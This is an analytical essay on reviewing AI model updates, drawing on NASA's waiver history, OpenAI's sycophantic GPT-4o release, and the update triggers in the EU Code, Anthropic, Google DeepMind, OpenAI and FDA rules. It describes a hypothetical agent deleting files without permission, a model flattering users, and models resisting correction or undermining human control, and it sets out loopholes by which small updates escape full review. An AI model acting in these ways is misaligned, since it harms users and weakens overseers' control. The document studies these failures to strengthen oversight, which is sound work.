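When a version fails a test or a control chart raises an alarm, the company can hold the release or let it through as an exception. Exceptions are sometimes right, because the test may be faulty or the update may fix something worse. At NASA, though, each exception became a reason for the next. By 2003 the shuttle programme was tracking 5,396 hazards, of which it classed 4,222 as able to destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 3,233 of these had waivers, which are recorded decisions to proceed despite an unmet requirement. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

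### What an anomaly record needs

An anomaly is any result that breaks a requirement or that nobody can explain, including a tester's unease. Whoever finds one should log it before anybody decides how serious it is. NASA instead added a foam strike to its problem database only after managers had declared it an In-Flight Anomaly, so engineers who searched the database could not see the full trend.

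The entry should quote the company's original requirement and state how far the new version falls short of it. Describing the version only as "slightly worse than the last release" omits any earlier decline. Testers can seldom quantify their unease, but they can attach the conversations that caused it and cite the passage in the company's statement of intended behaviour that the model seems to violate.

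The record should also include the anomaly's cause, or note that it is unknown. "The new reward for thumbs-up ratings makes the model flatter users" is more useful than "The model flatters users more" because it names a cause, which a team can test by retraining without that reward. If several changes act together, removing them one at a time may show little, and testing every combination of four changes means comparing 16 versions of the model. A company that cannot afford so many training runs should record the cause as unknown and either restrict the release accordingly or hold it.

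Reviewers should read all related anomalies together before deciding on the newest, and should also review open waivers as a group. If each of 20 waivers carries an independent 1% chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 18%.

Every waiver should name an owner and the release at which it ends. To extend the exception past that release, somebody has to justify it again from the original requirement, without citing the earlier waiver. If each release adds three waivers, 24 are open after eight releases when none expires, but there are never more than six when each covers only two releases. A company that decides the requirement itself is wrong should change it openly, through the re-basing procedure, instead of renewing the waiver.

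When waivers become embarrassing, people find other names for them. Seven members of the group that assessed NASA's preparations for flying again after the loss of Columbia describe an example in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). Critics had repeatedly told the shuttle programme that it had too many waivers. In February 2005, the fuel tank project announced that it would list the gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", and that this would make waivers unnecessary. A reviewer should therefore count unmet requirements, whatever the company calls them.

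Finally, the form should require evidence that the version meets the requirement, not evidence that it is dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked readers to imagine a shuttle manager saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Nobody can prove that a model is safe in every respect, so the demand for proof has to be limited to the requirement and the particular concern. Anyone who objects then gets a written answer and time for a test, but not a veto. Waiting does little harm if the version in use is sound. If the update repairs a serious fault, delay is also dangerous, and the reviewer has to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of approving the update.

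### One record through four releases

Suppose two companies each sell an AI agent that manages files. Both originally allow the agent to delete files without permission in at most 10 of 2,000 test tasks. Each company's first release exceeds this limit, and the two companies respond differently.

| Release | Handled badly | Handled well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 deletions. "Rare, and no customer has complained." The waiver has no end date. | 16 deletions, 6 over the limit, cause unknown. The head of agent safety signs a waiver that ends with release 2. Until then, customers can recover deleted files. |
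| 2 | 22 deletions. "Known issue, see release 1." | 22 deletions. The waiver has ended, so the release waits. Reviewers read all 38 cases and find that 31 happened after the agent had summarized a long task and dropped the instruction to ask first. Engineers fix the summaries. On new tasks there are 7 deletions, and the company releases the version. |
| 3 | 21 deletions. "Improving." Nobody logs it. | 8 deletions, no more common in long tasks than in short ones, as the explanation predicted. The record stays open for one more release. |
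| 4 | 34 deletions. A tester reports a lost project folder. Managers ask for proof that customers would lose data, and release the version. | 15 deletions, most of them in short tasks, which the explanation did not predict. The release waits. Engineers find that a new backup tool bypasses the permission check, and repair it. On new tasks there are 6. |

The first company ended up with more than three times the permitted number of deletions, although it never decided to accept that many. Its "improvement" at the third release was noise, since counts of this size typically vary by four or five. Its second entry also treated the first waiver as an explanation. The second company did not know the cause at first either, but its waiver expired before the problem became routine. When it read the cases together, it found a pattern that 16 cases might not have shown. Its explanation was specific enough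 to be tested, so when it failed at the fourth release, the engineers knew to look for another cause.

Real cases are often less tidy. If the 38 deletions had shared no feature, the company would have had to hold the second release, restrict what the agent could delete, or make a new case for an exception.

### What the Columbia Board recommended

The main organizational remedy in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* was an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards and would be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse trends, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly,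 and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA already had safety offices, but the shuttle programme they oversaw paid for their services. One official held four roles across the programme, the Johnson Space Center and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work before each launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Findings* describe the safety staff at the meetings about Columbia's foam strike as passive.

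The Board took much of its model from the US Navy. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, managers cannot adapt a requirement without approval from both the body that owns it and the body that checks compliance. The Navy's reactor programme records the reasons for every technical requirement, so that later engineers can judge whether they still hold. If nobody dissents in a discussion, its managers have to examine the issue critically themselves.

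An AI company could similarly give a team outside the product organization authority over behavioural requirements and waivers. The team would decide whether a version met the requirements, and product managers would decide when to release one that did. The team would need its own computing budget and full access to the models, because a right to object is of little use against people with more information and better means of analysis. NASA's safety staff often had to argue in committee at that disadvantage.

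### What followed at NASA

NASA had received similar advice before. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created a safety office in July 1986, but its head had no direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had later undone many of the other reforms under pressure to cut costs. It also noted that the number of changes NASA had made encouraged people to believe the system was safe.

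After Columbia, NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent testing, analysis and review. Crippen and colleagues acknowledged real improvements to the shuttle and its organization, but they also saw many of the old habits. The center formally asked for a pause to evaluate the computer models used to assess risk. Nobody acted on the request, though limited reviews came later. NASA changed the date of the next launch 14 times. The new date was often only months away, so engineers chose repairs they could finish quickly. Several said they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for two years.

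The programme also accepted the risk of ice damage to the doors on the orbiter's underside, citing "flight history" because ice had never caused critical damage there. Officials called the redesigned tank "safer" or even "fixed", although nobody had established how safe the old one was. NASA had opened its meetings to more people, but Crippen and colleagues wrote that "not many more were listening".

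They finished these observations before the shuttle flew again. On 26 July 2005, during the launch of STS-114, a large piece of foam broke off a different part of the tank but missed the orbiter. NASA stopped flights for nearly a year and removed the foam ramp that had shed the piece. In 2002, NASA had flown again while it was still studying the cause of a large foam loss, so its response in 2005 was better, even though the repair had failed.

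The shuttle made 22 flights after the Columbia accident, the last in 2011, without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a two-thirds chance that all 22 would return safely.

### How good the evidence for these remedies is

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board supported independent review by comparing launch failure rates. The Aerospace Corporation, a research organization free of schedule and cost pressure, checks US Air Force launches from the design stage onwards. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The Board credited the independent checks with the lower rate, but the rockets and the organizations that launched them differed in other ways too, and the figures came from a presentation at the corporation's own forum. Even if the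 comparison were fair, each group would need about 50 launches for a gap of that size to clearly exceed chance.

The Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but that record also reflects intensive training and relative protection from budget pressure. And the Board chose the Navy because it had succeeded, so its comparison would have left out organizations that had equally independent authorities and still had accidents.

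Cases from medicine and aviation give mixed evidence on whether independent review helps. The FDA committee that found the evidence for voriconazole inadequate kept a possibly weaker drug from becoming the next standard of comparison. But the US aviation regulator approved the longer lubrication interval that contributed to the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261, and Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's review of the 737 MAX. Outside approval is therefore not enough by itself. However, these are single cases, and none compares similar organizations with and without independent review.

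The shuttle's history is the best evidence available here on periodic review from scratch, and it is mixed. In 1996 a standing safety panel examined the programme's new contracting arrangements and found no unacceptable risks. Three years later, a specially appointed team concluded that managers were using past success to justify greater risk. The team had found the right problem more than three years before the loss of Columbia, but NASA did not solve it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board then recommended recertifying the whole shuttle, down to its materials, before flying it beyond 2010. The government's decision to retire the shuttle in 2010 removed most of the reason to recertify it.

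A check that takes less effort comes from the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining. Jones, Frank and colleagues, in *Self evaluation tool*, suggest asking whether the organization now accepts conditions it would have called unacceptable 12 or 24 months ago. People's memories change along with their standards, so an AI company should answer from its records. It could give the current results and the original requirements to reviewers who took no part in the earlier approvals, and withhold the approval history until they have decided.

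The evidence on dissent has a different weakness, which is that it comes from cases that investigators studied because they ended badly. Thiokol's engineers, the engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing, and OpenAI's testers all had good reason to worry, but nobody has counted the objections to flights and releases that went well. Suppose that one candidate in 20 has a serious fault that the tests miss, and that testers object to 60% of the faulty candidates and 10% of the sound ones. A candidate that testers object to would then have a 24% chance of such a fault, compared with 5% for candidates overall. About three in four objections would be false alarms, but each objection would still justify a few days of further testing. A company can replace these invented rates with its own if it logs every objection and what happened afterwards. Testers will object honestly only if false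 alarms do not harm their careers.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the flattering GPT-4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention any internal doubts. In the second (2 May), it reported testers' concerns and described how it had decided to release the update.

The update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among others. The offline tests and the A/B test gave good results, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company considered withholding the update because of its testers' subjective concerns alone, but decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought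 OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than its testers' concerns.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful. Users preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, which had become an important measure of success. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users.

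Accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. An anomaly record written before the launch would show which account is right. It might also have changed the launch decision, because the Model Spec set a requirement that nobody could show HH met. A suitable test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

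OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review rules. Reviewers must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch. OpenAI promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes later pre-release tests that use cases chosen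 because they were likely to produce bad answers.

These rules give testers' concerns more weight, but when OpenAI announced them, it did not say who decides whether a concern is serious enough to block a launch, or whether someone who overrules the testers has to record why.

### Normalization of deviance or one bad decision

The launch of HH looks like one bad decision. OpenAI overrode a warning to release the update, then withdrew it within days, admitted the mistake and tightened its rules. Tightening the rules after a failed prediction suggests that the company learned from it.

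OpenAI reversed the sudden increase in flattery in its HH update by restoring the previous version, a late-March model known internally as GG, but an earlier increase apparently remained. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It publicly described GG as more balanced, which was true compared with HH, but a reviewer who compared the next update with GG would have been using a baseline that Altman himself had criticized.

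In effect, OpenAI had granted GG a waiver without announcing an owner or an end date. The consequences may have been serious. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it did not attribute them to a particular version. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, but the incentive that had favoured HH remained. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

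The return to GG therefore fits normalization of deviance better than the launch of HH does, but the evidence covers only two updates, and Altman's remark is not a measurement. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If it still has those versions, it could run the same sycophancy test on all of them. A steady rise in sycophancy would point to normalization, while a single jump in April would point to one bad decision.

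## What current rules require when a model is updated

The review practices described so far work only as long as a company chooses to keep them. Published rules, some backed by law, also set out when an updated model needs a full review (here, the most thorough assessment each rule provides for). All these rules allow lighter checks for some changes, so a series of small updates will get a full review only if somebody adds up the changes or a review is due after a fixed time.

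### When the EU Code requires a full assessment

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm that are specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risks. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute hosts online, covers model updates.

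A company that signs the Code runs both lighter tests and full assessments on its models. The lighter tests can be automated, and they take place at trigger points that the company itself chooses and justifies, such as a date, an amount of training computation, or the moment when the model gets access to a new tool. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

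Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment before a model first goes on the market, and Measure 7.6 determines when the company must repeat it. The company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. If it later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, it must repeat the assessment and update the report. When the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it must do both before releasing the change.

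The Code's examples of reasons to reopen an assessment cover most kinds of update, including material changes in a model's capabilities, propensities (roughly, its dispositions), and affordances, such as the tools it can use. Narrowly avoiding a serious incident can also be a reason. NASA, by contrast, took foam strikes that did no serious harm as reassurance.

The explanation stays the same between reports, so it can serve as a fixed baseline. But the Code doesn't define "materially" or expressly tell companies to add up their changes. A company could look at each update alone, find no material change each time, and never repeat the assessment on these grounds. Signatories do agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and that favours counting the total change.

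For its most capable models, a company also has to repeat the assessment and send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every identified risk. A model that has drifted slowly does not qualify as unchanged, because the company has to compare it with the last report and even an immaterial change counts. The exception for an imminent successor usually moves the full assessment to that successor, which needs one before launch. The exception for similarly safe models could let a company avoid the six-monthly check entirely, depending on which models may serve as the reference.

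### Which models may serve as the safe reference

If a model is similarly safe, the company also does not have to involve independent evaluators before release, give them free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. The comparison is between single versions, so both updates and new models can qualify.

Appendix 2 sets conditions for both the reference model and the model compared with it. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

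The newer model must not introduce any materially different way for the harm to happen. On quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, it must score no higher than the reference model, though the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, the two models must have no known difference that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

These conditions protect better against new capabilities than against changed propensities. The comparison requires benchmarks only for capabilities, and a change in propensities or safeguards counts only if somebody knows about it. A version that has become less willing to accept correction could therefore pass if nobody has tested for that.

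The Code does not expressly settle whether a model approved by comparison can become the reference for the next one, but the stronger argument is that it cannot. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference or to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the models that relied on it. A model with those parts still missing has not completed the full assessment, so it could not have served as a reference. The Code's purpose also supports this reading. A company could argue the opposite, because every model must go through the full assessment before launch and the relief only shortens it, so a model approved by comparison has completed the assessment that applied to it. The AI Office could confirm the stricter reading in guidance.

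The difference could be large. Suppose a company regards a gain of up to 2 points on a test of dangerous capabilities as minor. If every reference must have had a full assessment, the relief covers a total gain of up to 2 points. If each approved version can become the next reference, the regulator would be allowing the company to compare each version only with the previous one. Ten versions could then gain 20 points in total without the company finding a material increase in risk at any step.

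### Anthropic's regular reports and extra analyses

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has both a fixed schedule and a trigger for large advances. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers some internal models and all models publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication.

For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, so it cannot simply show that the newest model is about as safe as its predecessor. It also has to keep its safeguards as its Risk Report describes them or record noteworthy departures, usually in the next Risk Report. It identifies these departures by comparing its safeguards with the previous report. A safeguard that weakened slightly before every report could appear each time as a small departure, and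 only the assessment of absolute risk would reveal the total weakening. Ratings such as "very low" and "low" may be too coarse to show it early.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card counts as such an analysis. If every release has a system card that covers these risks, each new model is compared with all earlier releases, including the most recent, and a series of small gains will never trigger the separate analysis. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version made approval harder under the BAC policy for medical software, but here a similar comparison makes a review less likely because the concern is gains in dangerous capability.

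The trigger for public releases also depends only on capability, so a model that was no more capable but less willing to accept correction would not set it off. Anthropic uses a broader test for internal models, which a change in disposition can meet. Once it determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

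The Risk Report partly corrects these weaknesses because it is due even if no single release was a big step. However, a version that Anthropic releases and replaces between two coverage dates might never appear in a report. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It does not review the results, so a series of releases that each complied would pass.

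When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Because this baseline is fixed, small gains across successive models add up until one model needs a report, and every more capable model after it needs one too.

### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's triggers

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule about what to compare an update with. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company carries out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. This assessment measures how close the model is to capabilities that could contribute to severe harm. Google then compares later versions with the last one that had this assessment, even if it has released several others since, so small gains add up in the comparison until the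 next assessment.

Google's framework requires a new assessment only if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. As under the EU Code, the company judges what is material. A model that becomes less cautious without becoming more capable does not meet the test. Google promises periodic assessments of models that may be stealthy and aware enough to undermine human control, and these can consider the models' dispositions, but the framework doesn't set how often they happen.

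Google also defines alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google's response may include updating the threshold. This is reasonable if better tests show the old threshold was too cautious. But if Google moved the threshold whenever a model reached it, the threshold would no longer give any warning, so the recorded reason for each move matters.

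OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that its newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. Small gains should eventually add up to meet this test, because the threshold does not move with each release. But the framework's examples include incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. Ten small, expected gains would not fit that description, and the framework doesn't specify which earlier version OpenAI should measure an increase against.

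OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the EU Code closely but words one exception more loosely. The Code excuses a company from the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, whereas OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities "have not materially changed". If a model became no more capable but refused fewer dangerous requests, this exception would not apply under the Code. It would apply under OpenAI's text, unless the company concluded that the change had undermined its earlier safety argument. OpenAI designed the framework to meet the Code's requirements, so this may be careless drafting, but a reviewer who worked only from OpenAI's text could miss the difference.

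Neither framework was made for problems like the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI published the current Preparedness Framework nine days before it began releasing that update, but the framework deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework has a lower threshold and covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The EU Code requires companies to consider public mental health when they look for systemic risks, but a risk counts only if it is specific to the most capable models.

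### Change plans for medical AI

US regulators deal with the problem by reviewing a series of updates before the first one is made. In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer with such a plan can update its software after authorization without submitting a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

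According to the summary page of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the device. In slides on a related draft for all medical devices, the FDA adds that the tests need acceptance criteria defined in advance.

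The impact assessment contains the most explicit cumulative comparison in any of these rules. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, manufacturers should compare the device after each change with the unmodified device, and discuss the cumulative impact of all the changes. The unmodified device is therefore a fixed baseline, and the manufacturer has to consider the combined impact of the changes before making the first one.

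However, this assessment is a forecast. A plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain its software whenever new hospital data arrive, and nobody can know what the tenth retraining will do. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* reports that the draft for all devices recommends that a plan include "only a limited number" of modifications, but a manufacturer can make a single type of modification many times.

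The acceptance criteria therefore matter most. They protect against accumulated loss if they limit the loss relative to the authorized device, but if they limit it only relative to the version in use, they permit the same decline as the Reset policy in the simulations of medical software. The company IntuitionLabs notes that a change outside the plan does not automatically need a new application, because the manufacturer first assesses it under the ordinary rules for modified devices.

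### Ten small updates under each rule

Suppose a company fully assesses and reports on a model at launch, then releases ten updates, one every three weeks. Each update raises the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by 2 points and lowers its refusal rate for dangerous requests by 1 point. The safety argument at launch holds as long as the score rises by less than 10 points in total and the refusal rate falls by less than 4. After each full review, the company writes a new argument with the same limits. The company analyses the relevant risks of every update in a system card.

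The fourth update reaches the refusal limit, and the fifth reaches the capability limit. Six months after launch, the eighth update is in use. For the medical rule, the measure that falls is the share of ill patients that a diagnostic program identifies.

| Rule | What the company compares an update with | When a full review occurs |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, if the company adds up changes | Argument in the last Model Report | Before updates 4 and 8 |
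| EU Code, if it judges each update alone | Version in use | At six months, after update 8 |
| EU Code, if each version can be the next safe reference | Version in use | Never |
| Anthropic | Most capable model already analysed in public | At six months at the latest, after update 8 |
| Google DeepMind | Last version with a critical capability assessment | With updates 5 and 10 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not specified | With update 5 under the general test; never if only unexpected gains count |
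| FDA plan, limits set against the authorized device | Authorized device | Before the series; update 4 then fails and cannot go out under the plan |
| FDA plan, limits set against the version in use | Version in use | Only before the series |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would give the same results as the first two rows. Google's first review comes one update later than the EU Code's because Google's framework counts only the gain in capability, not the loss of refusals.

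Anthropic's result depends partly on how much it publishes. If it published no system cards for the updates, the launch model would remain the comparison point until the next public analysis. Update 5 would be 10 points more capable than the launch model, which could trigger a separate analysis well before the Risk Report at six months. Publishing a system card for every update prevents this by moving the comparison point each time. Readers still get an analysis of each update, but none has to measure the change since launch. The Risk Report at six months might also describe update 7 instead of update 8, because its coverage date can be 30 days earlier.

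Even two full reviews would not limit the total change. Under the strictest reading of the EU Code, the company could justify a refusal rate 4 points lower at the fourth update and another 4 points lower at the eighth, and end the series 10 points below the launch model. Each review would renew the allowance, just as moving a baseline does. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, and a company may not go ahead if it finds a risk unacceptable. But the company only has to define the tiers in terms of capabilities, so it need not set a minimum for refusals or for accepting correction.

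### The case for lighter review

A full review of every update would take too long. Under the EU Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. In the example, a new update is ready every 15 working days, so each evaluation would still be under way when the next had to begin. Ten evaluations in a row would take at least 200 working days. A company could run some in parallel, but it would need more specialists to interpret the results.

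Reviews may also get worse if they are too frequent. Anthropic abandoned its original three-month interval for comprehensive assessments partly because it found that teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. OpenAI made a similar argument when it revised the Preparedness Framework, writing that faster releases call for automated tests that can keep up, along with periodic deeper investigations to check that those tests are right.

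Delay is dangerous when an update repairs a fault. If attackers are using a new jailbreak, a four-week evaluation leaves the old version exposed for four more weeks. The current rules mostly avoid this delay, because a repair that only makes a model safer does not undermine the earlier safety argument. The EU Code also lets a company that acts in good faith deliver its Model Report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim version. A company that restores a fully assessed version should not need to assess it again unless new evidence has cast doubt on it.

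But a company cannot know that a repair only makes the model safer until it tests for side effects. Kaplan's small model refused fewer harmful requests even after retraining on correct medical advice. If a rule exempted small or well-meant changes from every test, the company would miss a drop in refusals like this one.

Adding up changes takes much less work than fully reviewing each one. In the example, it leads to two full assessments instead of ten, or about 40 working days instead of 200. The extra routine work is running the last fully assessed version through the same automated tests as each update. An urgent repair could go out as soon as it passed these tests, and any change it caused would count towards the total that triggers the next full assessment.
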